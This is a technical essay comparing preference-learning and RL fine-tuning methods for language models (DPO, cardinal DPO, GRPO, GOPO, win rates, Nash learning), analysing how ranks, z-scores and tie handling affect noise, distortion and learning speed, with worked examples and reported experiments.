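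Their three training experiments compare DPO with a version they call cardinal DPO (CDPO). Both methods treat β × log(π/π_ref) as the model's implicit reward for a response. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry logistic loss to increase the preferred response's implicit reward relative to the other response's. CDPO instead uses squared error to fit the difference between the two implicit rewards to the stated amount.

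In the first experiment, labelers judged two models that differ on only three prompts, which is few enough for a person to say which model is better overall. Training could adjust a single number, the share of each model in a mixture, and a method counted as correct if it gave more weight to the labeler's preferred model. CDPO was correct in 90.27% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.29%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 91.67% right and DPO 33.33%. (These add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the labeler is indifferent.)

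This is the cleanest of the three experiments because it directly compares counting wins with adding up amounts. If each model gives one fixed response per prompt, DPO selects the model that wins on more prompts, and CDPO selects the one with the larger total willingness to pay. Squared error on plain win-or-lose labels would also select the model with more wins, so the change of loss function can't explain the result. Counting wins did quite well, and using amounts added 7 percentage points. One reason for caution is that Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the labeling set-up and expanded the one that looked promising.

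The second experiment is an ordinary training run with simulated preferences. A reward model scored pairs of responses. CDPO received the differences in score, while DPO received only which response scored higher. Both methods trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO reached about 50% higher average reward and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was mostly on pairs with medium and large score gaps, and the two methods did about equally well on pairs with small gaps.

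Here the reward model that produced the labels also graded the results, so CDPO trained on scores from its own grader. The experiment therefore estimates how much a developer loses by discarding gaps that are known to be right, but it can't show whether gaps are right in practice. The loss function also changed along with the labels. Logistic loss on a single label always improves as the gap widens, whereas squared error has a specific target, and this difference could affect training regardless of the information in the labels. A better control would keep the squared error and set every target gap to the same size.

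The third experiment repeats this training with the human data.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, style differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
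| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, CDPO does better than DPO where people care more and clearly worse on style. But both methods are close to chance on the unweighted measure, and their scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, are low and have no error bars. The results also vary widely with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranks 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both get 34%, well below chance. CDPO never does worse than DPO on the weighted measures, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The two methods are practically tied on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

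Even if taken at face value, these experiments measure what is lost when labels record only a win or a loss, and ranks contain more information than that. In a group of eight, GOPO places the best and worst responses seven times as far apart as two responses with adjacent ranks, while win-or-loss labels treat both pairs the same. If scores are fairly evenly spaced and their spread is similar across prompts, ranks preserve much of the information CDPO uses.

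A bigger problem with using this work as an argument against ranking is that the scores developers rank usually come from reward models trained on comparisons. If Whitfill and Slocum are right that Bradley–Terry gaps don't measure importance, then ranking those scores doesn't discard information about importance, because the scores never had it. Their argument counts against ranking mainly when the reward already has a meaningful scale, for example because people supplied amounts.

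### The case for win rate

Choi and colleagues defend ranking on similar grounds. They argue that comparison training mainly teaches a reward model how to order responses, and they describe the magnitudes of learned rewards as noisy, poorly calibrated and sensitive to distribution shift, which happens here when the trained model starts to write responses unlike those in the comparison data.

The part about distribution shift is plausible, although a shift can also reverse the order. The claim that comparison training mainly teaches order seems too strong to me for the Bradley–Terry loss, which penalizes gaps that are too large as well as too small.

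If 75% of people prefer one response to another, a score gap of 1.1 maximizes the likelihood. With enough data, the gaps indicate how often people agree, even if they indicate little about how important the difference is.

Choi and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter between prompts either. They compare GOPO with GRPO, and both methods drop each prompt's spread, so GOPO's better results bear only on the spacing within a group. One of their measures of success is the average raw reward, which adds up the very magnitudes they distrust. (They also report win rates from a language-model judge, which avoid this difficulty.)

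Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, so it can be any increasing function of the true reward. That is enough to choose the best response to one prompt, but not to choose between improvements on different prompts, because a nonlinear increasing function can change which improvement gives the larger total reward.

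Zhang and Ranganath make a more fundamental case for win rate. They ask which ways of evaluating a model rest on preference data alone, and they impose two requirements. With a single prompt, a single response and a single rival, the evaluation must be a strictly increasing function h of the probability that people prefer the response. In all other cases it must be an average, with prompts, responses and rivals weighted by how often they occur. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both requirements have the form

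average of h(probability that the response beats its rival)

If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds and Bradley–Terry holds, it is the average reward plus a constant. The choice of h greatly affects how much an improvement counts. An increase from 50% to 60% adds 0.10 to the win rate and 0.41 to the log-odds, while an increase from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.009 to the win rate but 2.3 to the log-odds. The comparisons give no reason to prefer one h over another. Under Bradley–Terry with no KL penalty, the best model is the same for every h, because each prompt's best response is the same. When the model has to make trade-offs, the best model can depend on h.

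However, the same h applies to every prompt. The spelling fix and the medical correction win equally often, so they get equal credit under every h. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem and Whitfill and Slocum's theorem therefore rest on the same fact, that comparisons don't show how much one prompt matters relative to another. Zhang and Ranganath infer that evaluation should do without this information, while Whitfill and Slocum infer that developers should collect it. Zhang and Ranganath's inference is sound for a developer who knows nothing about what matters beyond the comparisons, but a developer who knows that medical errors are worse than spelling errors has no reason to limit evaluation to win rate.

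Sriraman and Block's case for win rate has a similar limit. Win rate and expected reward lead to the same choices when rewards are simply right or wrong, so the dispute concerns graded rewards. For graded rewards, the earlier proofs that best-of-N is suboptimal rely on rare responses with very high rewards. Sriraman and Block point out that such responses hardly affect win rate, which is why best-of-N can be optimal for it. A developer who worries about rare extremes therefore has a reason to want a different target.

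In practice, the choice of target may matter less than either side suggests. Zhang and Ranganath found that how well a model was optimized predicted its performance better than the choices that change which model is best in theory.

### Users who care by different amounts

The discussion so far has assumed one set of preferences, the developer's. When a model serves many users, the problem of importance arises within a single prompt, because some users may care a great deal about a difference that others barely notice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a 2025 paper, restates an earlier result that anonymous comparisons can't reveal users' average reward when their preferences differ in this way.

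Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(γ × (u(y) − u(y′))). A small γ means that users choose almost at random, and a large γ means that they nearly always choose the response with the higher utility. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio

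best achievable average utility ÷ average utility of the trained model

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users can end up with a fifth of the utility they could have had.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ))/(1 − e^(−γ))

even with unlimited users. This is 1.08 at γ = 1, 2.5 at γ = 5 and 5.0 at γ = 10.

The proof balances a few users who care a lot against many who care a little. Suppose that γ = 10 and that 4.8% of users have utility 1 for response a and 0 for all others, while the remaining users have utility 0 for a and 0.01 for each of the others. A utility gap of 1 raises the preferred response's chance of winning about 0.5 above even, and a gap of 0.01 raises it 0.025 above even. The first gap is a hundred times larger but has only twenty times the effect, because the logistic function flattens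 out. With these group sizes the two effects cancel, so every comparison between two responses comes out 50–50. Response a is therefore indistinguishable from the others in the data, even though its average utility is 0.048, five times theirs. When there are many responses, a method that has to guess will almost always miss a.

Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Without a KL limit, standard RLHF picks the response that wins the largest share of its comparisons, a voting rule known as the Borda count. (DPO does the same in this setting.) Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for a model that no other permitted model beats on average. For large γ, the distortions are:

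| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about γ and γ²/4 | can grow exponentially with γ |
| Nash learning | about γ/2 | about γ/2 |
| Best possible guarantee | about γ/2 | about γ/2 |

Nash learning reaches the limit exactly. Its model wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted model, including the one with the highest average utility. A user's utility gap changes the chance of winning by between σ(γ) − ½ and γ/4 times the gap. Averaging over users, the Nash model must therefore have at least (σ(γ) − ½) ÷ (γ/4) of the best model's average utility, which is about one fifth at γ = 10.

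The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference model. Most users in the example love response c, mildly like a and don't care for b, while a tiny minority loves b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. Response a almost always loses these, while b wins the minority's votes, so the reward model scores b above a even though a's average utility is far higher. The reference model almost never writes c, and the KL limit prevents the trained model from writing it much more often. That leaves a and b, and RLHF favors b because of its higher score. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference model itself.

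These bounds describe what gets lost when people's preferences become comparisons, before any rank transform. In the last example the reward model's order is already wrong, so keeping its score gaps wouldn't help. The best method here works from win rates and never fits a reward, but it needs the actual probabilities, since the way users waver is the only sign of how much they care. As γ grows and users stop wavering, the guarantee becomes worthless. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the same point about deterministic choices, which don't show how strongly people prefer one option.

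Brodkey and colleagues also measured distortion on real ratings and found losses much smaller than the worst case. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities, generated one comparison per person, and tested the results on held-out people. Each person always chose the coffee they had rated higher, so no theoretical guarantee applied. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off of six overlapping groups, which was worse than serving the coffees at random (1.12). A method that accounts for a person's groups, such as age or coffee expertise, reduced the 1.28 to 1.08.

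That method also learns only from comparisons, so its gain came from information about who the users were, not how strongly they felt. Brodkey and colleagues prove that the distortion for a group approaches 1 when its members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to give it. Coffee is a low-stakes case with four options, and the ratings are only a proxy for utility, but the result suggests that keeping only the order of preferences loses little when the people a model serves largely agree on what is best, and loses more when a few of them have much more at stake than the rest.

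## Near-tied responses and gradients driven by noise

Training on order alone works only as well as the reward model's ordering. The reward model makes the most mistakes on responses that are nearly equal, and ranking gives those comparisons as much weight as the easy ones.

### A near-tie, step by step

The four responses to prompt B score 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. Treat these as the true scores, and suppose that the reward model adds an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. The difference between two scores then contains two errors, which together have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or 0.14. The reward model reverses two neighbours whenever this combined error outweighs their true gap of 0.01. In general,

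chance of the wrong order = Φ(−gap/(√2 × error))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and "error" is the standard deviation for one response. Neighbours on B come out in the wrong order 47% of the time, and even the best and the worst response do so 42% of the time. The chance falls to 24% when the gap is as large as the error, to 8% when it is twice as large and to 2% when it is three times as large.

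The same curve appears in Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, in which a person prefers one response to another with probability Φ(difference in reward). *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) lists this model and Bradley–Terry as the two classical comparison models. The randomness in Thurstone's model is in people's choices, while here it is in the reward model's scores.

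In a group of four, GOPO spaces adjacent ranks 4/3 apart, so if the top two responses on B trade places, the better one gets 0.67 and the worse one gets 2. Averaged over all possible scoring errors, the four advantages are 0.22, 0.07, −0.07 and −0.22, about a ninth of what error-free scores would give. But each update still assigns the full 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, in an order that is entirely right about 6% of the time, compared with 4% for random shuffling. About 1.3% of the mean square advantage comes from the true order and the rest is noise, so the model takes a full-sized step in a nearly random direction.

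Independent errors tend to cancel over many prompts, so they mostly waste steps and make training less steady. Errors that favour the same kind of response everywhere are more dangerous. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the reward model adds 0.05 to the longer one. With the same random error as before, the longer response scores higher 64% of the time, and without random error it always does. Ranking then pushes the model towards longer answers on every near-tied prompt, and the push doesn't average out.

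### What ranks share with z-scores

Z-scores have the same problem on prompt B. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write each score as a true value f plus noise with variance τ², so the variance of a group's scores is roughly Var(f) + τ². Z-scoring divides by the square root of this variance, which gives every prompt the same total weight whether the variance comes from f or from the noise. On B, the variance is 0.000125 for the true scores and 0.01 for the noise, so only about 1.4% of the mean square z-score comes from the true differences, practically the same as for ranks.

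Centring makes the update on B smaller, but noise still makes up more than 98% of the signal. Centred advantages are typically about 0.09 on B and 1.12 on the evenly spaced prompt C, so B's noise is weighted about 8% as heavily as C's signal. With z-scores or ranks, the two are weighted equally.

Prompt A has a clear winner and three losers with rewards of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2. Z-scores divide by the spread, which is large here, so a scoring error of 0.1 moves a z-score by about 0.06, and all three losers stay near −0.6 whatever order they come out in. GOPO uses ranks instead, and the first two losers come out in the wrong order 24% of the time. Each such mistake moves both advantages by 1.33 and changes their signs, so training makes the worse of the two more likely and the better one less likely.

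In larger groups, ranking can misplace more of the losing responses. If a group of eight has one clear winner and seven responses of equal quality, the z-scores are 2.65 for the winner and −0.38 for each of the others. GOPO gives three of the seven a positive advantage, and which three depends on scoring error.

### Exact ties

Exact ties occur when the reward is pass or fail, when the model writes the same response twice, or when scores are rounded. Rank transforms need a rule for ties, but z-scores don't, because equal scores get equal z-scores and a fully tied group gets all zeros.

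The usual way to handle ties is to give tied responses the average of the ranks they occupy, which amounts to counting a tie as half a win. In a group of eight with five passes and three failures, the passes occupy ranks 1 to 5, so each gets a rank of 3. Each pass has a GOPO advantage of 0.86, and each failure has −1.43. If all eight responses tie, each has an advantage of 0.

Breaking ties arbitrarily, for example by storage order, gives the five passing responses advantages of 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29 and −0.29. Because the last advantage is negative, training would make one correct answer less likely for no reason. In a fully tied group, all the advantages, from 2 down to −2, would come only from the tie-breaking.

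Choi and colleagues don't say how to rank responses with equal rewards. They define the rank as a mapping from the G responses to the numbers 1 to G, and their proof about the size of GOPO's advantages uses each number exactly once, so ties must be broken somehow. They designed GOPO for reward models with continuous scores, where exact ties are rare, so the omission probably had little effect on their results, but it would matter to anyone who applied the formula to pass/fail rewards.

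Average ranks don't help with near-ties. A difference of 0.000001 still counts as a full win.

### What happens when training drops the division

Li and colleagues tested whether inflated noise does harm in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using GRPO, with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation, on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used eight responses per prompt and a Bradley–Terry-style reward model.

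| Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, corrected for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, uncorrected | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

They repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favour diverse responses. With the first, the length-corrected AlpacaEval result rose by 5.3 points and the Arena-Hard result by 6.6. With the second, the AlpacaEval result rose by 3.5 points and the Arena-Hard result fell by 0.9. They report that the division neither helped nor hurt on competition maths, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

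The first half of the evidence is fairly consistent, although the intervals for the two Arena-Hard figures in the table barely overlap. But this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because dropping the division also gives more weight to prompts where the responses really differ a lot, which could help even with a perfect reward model.

The maths result is weaker support than it looks. In a group of eight with a pass/fail reward, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one response passes and at most 0.5, when four pass. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero with or without the division. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore changes the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of 1.5 at most, whereas the true spreads of B and C differ by a factor of a hundred. Dropping the division should have little effect on maths even if noise plays no part. A stronger test would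 be to add artificial noise to a reward with known true values and measure whether the benefit of dropping the division grows.

None of these runs used ranks, but the result applies to rank-based transforms to the extent that they also give every prompt the same total weight.

### A tiny bonus that takes over the update

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive an extreme case. They use test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model answers each problem several times and treats its most common answer as correct. In their version, responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get −1. They then adjust the rewards of the majority responses by at most 0.05 either way, according to patterns in the model's token probabilities. The adjustment is far too small to rank a minority response above a majority one.

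When all the responses agree, though, the main reward is the same for everyone and drops out. The advantage becomes

(adjustment − mean adjustment) ÷ (standard deviation of the adjustments + 0.000001)

Making every adjustment ten times smaller shrinks the top and the bottom together, so the advantages hardly change. They have a standard deviation of about 1 even though the rewards differ by 0.1 at most. If seven responses agree and one doesn't, the main reward keeps the standard deviation near 0.7, and an adjustment of 0.05 is worth only about 0.07. (If the adjustments are exactly equal in a unanimous group, the advantages stay at zero.)

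Ranking a unanimous group by adjusted reward would have the same effect. Z-scores include a small constant that shrinks them toward zero when rewards differ by only about a millionth, but ranks have no such constant.

Gwak and Ritter also ran a control that replaced the token statistics with random scores, so that unanimous groups trained on pure noise. After two passes over 30 competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 26.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 25.5% without any adjustment. The difference is well within the uncertainty of such tests, so the noise did no visible harm. However, the run was very short, and a reward model's errors, unlike random scores, often favour particular kinds of response.

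### Why win rates can look like a cure

Wang and colleagues also blame the inflation of small score differences, but propose win rates as the remedy. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against two reward models, HPSv2 and UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

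The eight images for a prompt started from the same random noise, so they tended to be similar and get similar scores. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of those scores then turned trivial differences into large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call the "illusory advantage". They argue that win rates avoid this problem by being spread out between 0 and 1.

That argument leaves out the last step of the method, which converts the win rates to z-scores. In the derivation, the gradient grows in proportion to 1/(standard deviation), but the score differences in the numerator shrink as the standard deviation does. The mean square advantage is 1 either way, so win rates can't reduce the weight of a near-tied group.

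Their most informative experiment keeps the UnifiedReward scores and changes only how training uses them, by converting them to win rates within each group.

| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a separate pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

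Both benchmarks check whether an image matches its prompt. On UniGenBench, the switch to win rates accounts for 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain, and the pairwise judge accounts for the rest. The scores have no error bars, so the 0.7-point difference could be chance. Wang and colleagues also show sample images that darken much less after the switch. They conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilizing factor, and the images support this better than the benchmark scores do.

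Both findings can hold, because scoring errors aren't limited to near-ties. Suppose that seven images score between 3.00 and 3.06 and that an eighth gets 3.50 only because it is dark. The dark image's z-score is 2.63. If training uses win rates instead, the image's final advantage is 1.53, the most that any image in a group of eight can get when the verdicts follow a single ranking. Win rates therefore limit how much one badly overrated image can gain, which could slow the drift. But they also spread the other seven images' advantages from 1.09 down to −1.53, although their scores differ by at most 0.06. Whether win rates help overall depends on which is more common, large errors on a few images or small errors on many.

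Li and colleagues reduced the weight of near-tied groups. Wang and colleagues kept that weight the same but changed how it was divided within each group. Each change could improve on z-scores, so the two results don't conflict.

The pairwise judge may also help because it compares both images at once, so it may make fewer mistakes about which is better. When its verdicts contradict one another, the win rates are less spread out, which is a sign of a near-tie. If eight images are equally good and the judge in effect flips a coin for each pair, the win rates have a typical spread of 0.19, compared with 0.33 when the verdicts form a perfect ranking. Converting the win rates to z-scores removes this difference, so Wang and colleagues might do better to skip the conversion.

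They also tested robustness by reversing each verdict with a probability of 10% during training. The UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92, which is still well above the result of training on scores. But verdicts on near-ties are far noisier than this. Reversing verdicts at random with probability p multiplies the average difference between two win rates by 1 − 2p, so 80% of the signal remains when p is 10%, but only 6% remains when p is 47%. The reversals were also independent of what the images looked like, so the experiment covered random error but not bias.

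### Are small differences worth amplifying?

Choi and colleagues, however, present GOPO as a way to "amplify even small but reliable ordinal differences" between responses, and contrast it with methods that favour prompts with large reward variation.

The important word is "reliable", and a small gap can indeed be reliable if the errors on two responses are mostly shared. A reward model might overrate every response to a prompt because it misreads the question, for example, and that error cancels in the comparison. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance of the wrong order becomes

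Φ(−gap/(error × √(2(1 − ρ))))

With an error of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.99 between the errors, neighbouring responses on B are ranked in the wrong order 24% of the time, compared with 47% when the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.999, this falls to 1%. Amplification is easiest to justify here, because when all the responses to a prompt are similar, small but reliable differences may be all that is left to learn from.

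Choi and colleagues don't measure how reliable their reward models are when responses score nearly the same. GRPO also magnifies small reward differences within a group, so GOPO's better results suggest only that assigning distinct advantages to lower-ranked responses with nearly equal rewards doesn't severely harm training.

Results on choosing the best response suggest the opposite. Luo and colleagues bound the true reward lost by always picking the response with the highest estimated score. In general, their bound shrinks with the cube root of the reward model's mean squared error, but it can shrink almost in proportion to that error if the best response has a clear lead on most prompts. A thousandfold cut in squared error then reduces the bound by a factor approaching a thousand, instead of ten. A wide lead helps because scoring errors are less likely to change which response comes first.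 Picking the wrong one of two near-tied responses also loses almost no reward, only 0.01 for neighbours on B, yet ranking gives that choice as much weight as one between responses whose rewards differ by 4.

Even a correctly ordered near-tie means little if the scores follow Bradley–Terry. A lead of 0.01 means that 50.25% of people prefer the higher-scoring response. A developer would need about 150,000 votes on that pair to reduce the margin of error to 0.25 percentage points, the amount by which that share exceeds half. Amplifying small gaps therefore makes sense when they come from a precise measure of something important, but seems hard to justify when the score was learned from human comparisons.

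### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is to skip groups whose scores are too close together. With an error of 0.1 per response, a cutoff of 0.2 on the group's standard deviation would almost always skip B and would keep A, C and D. But skipping a group wastes the work of generating and scoring its responses, and loses any real differences between them. If most groups are tightly clustered, as in the image experiments, little training data may remain. The cutoff also doesn't help with A, where the winner's score makes the spread large even though the losers are nearly tied.

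A tie margin works on pairs instead of groups. Two responses count as tied, with half a win each, unless their scores differ by more than the margin. With a margin of 0.3, A's advantages become 2, −0.67, −0.67 and −0.67, which removes the false differences between the losers. On B, large errors would still cause one response to be ranked above the other in about 3% of pairs, compared with all pairs under plain ranking. The margin also creates a sharp cutoff, so a gap of 0.29 is a tie but a gap of 0.31 is a full win. A developer could also let annotators declare ties and train the reward model on those labels. Luo and colleagues mention two established comparison models for this, Rao–Kupper and Davidson. This bases the margin on people's judgements instead of a guess, but it requires new labels.

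Soft win rates avoid the edge because they change smoothly with the score gap. A gap of 0.01 gives 0.5025 and a gap of 4 gives 0.982, so a near-tie has almost no effect while a clear win gets nearly full credit. On B, with the scoring error included, the update is about a tenth the size of C's. This works only if the scoring error is small compared with 1, the scale on which the logistic function bends. If the error were 2 per response, two equally good responses would differ by more than 3 points 29% of the time, and the higher-scoring one would get a soft win rate above 0.95. Dividing all scores by 5 first would protect against that, but would also lower the credit for a true gap of 4 from 0.98 to 0.69.

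Tie margins, like soft win rates, lose most of their benefit if the developer then converts the win rates to z-scores. For instance, if the margin leaves only one pair untied in a group of four responses, the win rates are 0.67, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33, and the z-scores are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. GRPO does this conversion by default, so a developer has to turn it off to keep the benefit.

Reducing the error itself takes a lot of compute. Averaging the scores of several reward models with independent errors divides the error by the square root of the number of models. Lowering the chance of misordering B's neighbours from 47% to 24% would take a hundred models, and any bias they share would remain. A pairwise judge takes less compute than that. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, it raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds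 with groups of sixteen.

Cutoffs, margins and soft win rates all depend on the size of score gaps, which ranking was meant to avoid, but they depend on it much less than training on raw scores does. A developer only has to know roughly how large a gap must be before the order is reliable, and can estimate this by checking how often the reward model agrees with held-out human comparisons at different gap sizes.

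## Effects on learning speed

A full-sized update on a near-tied prompt can waste training steps, but very small updates make learning slow. To compare these effects, it helps to calculate how much one step with a given set of advantages increases the reward.

### From advantages to gains

Each update is a sum of advantage × ∇ log π(y | x). Under plain gradient ascent, doubling every advantage therefore doubles the step, just as doubling the learning rate would. To see what the step gains, take a simplified model with one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A small first step then raises a prompt's average score by

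learning rate × sum over y of π(y)² × (score − mean score) × advantage

If the four responses to each example prompt are equally likely, the gains per unit of learning rate are:

| Advantages | A: one clear winner | B: near-tie | C and D: evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred scores | 0.79 | 0.00003 | 0.31 |
| z-scores | 0.44 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |
| GOPO | 0.53 | 0.0042 | 0.42 |
| GOPO ÷ 1.49 | 0.35 | 0.0028 | 0.28 |

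The last row shows GOPO with its advantages scaled down to the same mean square as z-scores. Z-scores and ranks make the update on B as large as the update on C, but the gain on B is still a hundred times smaller, because the reward on B can improve so little.

GOPO beats z-scores in every column only because its advantages are larger. When the advantages are equal in size, the two methods tie on prompts with evenly spaced scores, and GOPO gains 20% less on A. More generally, when responses are equally likely, advantages proportional to the centred scores raise a prompt's average score fastest for their size. Z-scores are proportional to the centred scores, so rank-based advantages of the same size can match them but not beat them.

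### Why low reward variance slows training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows training on raw scores, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. Reward variance is the variance of the scores given to a model's own responses to a prompt.

In the simplified model, the gradient for a response's logit is π(y) × (score − mean score). The squares of these terms add up to at most the reward variance, so the gradient's length is at most the reward's standard deviation. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives also shrink with the variance, which prevents a tiny gradient from growing quickly once training begins.

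For general language models, they prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

In the simplified model, the minimum time is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises the minimum tenfold under the general bound and about thirtyfold under the simplified one. Training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest.

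Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using the strong reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels and made a sixth reward by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They trained the language model with RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

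The compressed reward ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. The five trained reward models ranked 59–66% of the language model's own response pairs correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses, though these figures come from only a handful of rewards. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner with the trained reward models and sometimes fell.

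### What equalizing the variance does

Ranking would erase the difference between the compressed reward and the original, since both put the responses in the same order. Z-scores would bring the two much closer but preserve any change in relative spacing. With exact gradients, either transform would remove the slowdown that Razin and colleagues describe, because it sets the variance of each prompt's scores to a fixed constant.

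In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. Razin and colleagues warn that scaling up the rewards also scales up the noise in this estimate, and in preliminary experiments scaling didn't change their results. They also divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance across prompts, but the reward models that had led to slow learning still did.

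Both tests used one multiplier per reward model, but z-scores and ranks effectively use a different one for each prompt. Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat a comparison of public reward models, but not to compare the two rewards with identical order, which would have tested equalization directly.

There are theoretical results on both sides. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that, under mild conditions, dividing by the standard deviation gives a better guaranteed convergence rate than no normalization. They link a prompt's reward variance to the local curvature of the objective, so the division adapts the step size to that curvature. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, the normalization schemes were statistically indistinguishable. They attribute this to the prompts being too similar for the division to help.

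*RAGEN-2* (2026), however, proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's normalized gradient is inversely proportional to its reward variance, all else being equal. Equalization therefore speeds up learning when small reward differences are real and the gradient estimate is good, but otherwise mostly adds noise.

### GOPO's larger updates

GOPO equalizes the prompts as GRPO does, but its updates are also larger. Choi and colleagues prove this for a single prompt, without clipping. They hold the advantages fixed and ask how far the update strays from its average because the sampled responses have different gradients. If these deviations are uncorrelated across responses and have mean square σ², then

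mean squared noise = (σ²/G) × average squared advantage

The paper's lemma gives an average squared advantage of 1 for GRPO and 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)) for GOPO, where G is the group size. The ratio of GOPO's squared noise to GRPO's is therefore also 4(G + 1)/(3(G − 1)). It is 4 for pairs, 1.71 for groups of eight and 1.38 for groups of 64, and approaches 4/3 as groups grow. In groups of eight, GOPO's root-mean-square advantage is about 31% larger than GRPO's (√1.71 ≈ 1.31).

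This theorem concerns only the noise in the gradient, although Choi and colleagues call it "Larger Gradient Norms". When a group's rewards are evenly spaced, GOPO also multiplies the useful part of the update by 1.31, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve.

For a small update, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one grows with the square of the update's length, so an update 1.31 times as long in the same direction produces 1.71 times the KL divergence. The paper uses this to explain the steep rise in KL divergence in its summarization runs.

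### GOPO's experiments

Choi and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts, open-ended chat and following instructions. Each training step used 128 prompts with 8 responses each. Two public reward models scored the responses, one of which was used only in the smallest model's chat runs.

GOPO had a higher average reward than GRPO throughout training, on both training and validation prompts. On summarization, it matched GRPO's final validation reward after 250 of 500 steps with the smallest model and after 100 of 200 with the largest. On chat, it did so after 125 of 200 steps with the largest model.

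They also asked GPT-5 to compare the two methods' responses at the same training step. The judge picked a winner on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the majority decided. GOPO's win rates ranged from 46% to 62% across checkpoints and sampling temperatures. Averaged over the three temperatures, they were:

| Model and task | All checkpoints | First three | Last three |
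|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summarization | 55% | 54% | 56% |
| 1.7B, chat | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| 4B, summarization | 53% | 57% | 50% |
| 4B, chat | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| 8B, summarization | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| 8B, chat | 53% | 52% | 54% |

If GOPO only sped up learning, it would take an early lead that disappeared as GRPO caught up. Only the 4B summarization run shows this pattern. In the other runs, GOPO's lead lasted or was small throughout. Choi and colleagues also compared GRPO's final models with early GOPO checkpoints that had matched GRPO's final validation reward. The GOPO checkpoints won 50–53% of the time, so they had reached about the same quality in fewer steps.

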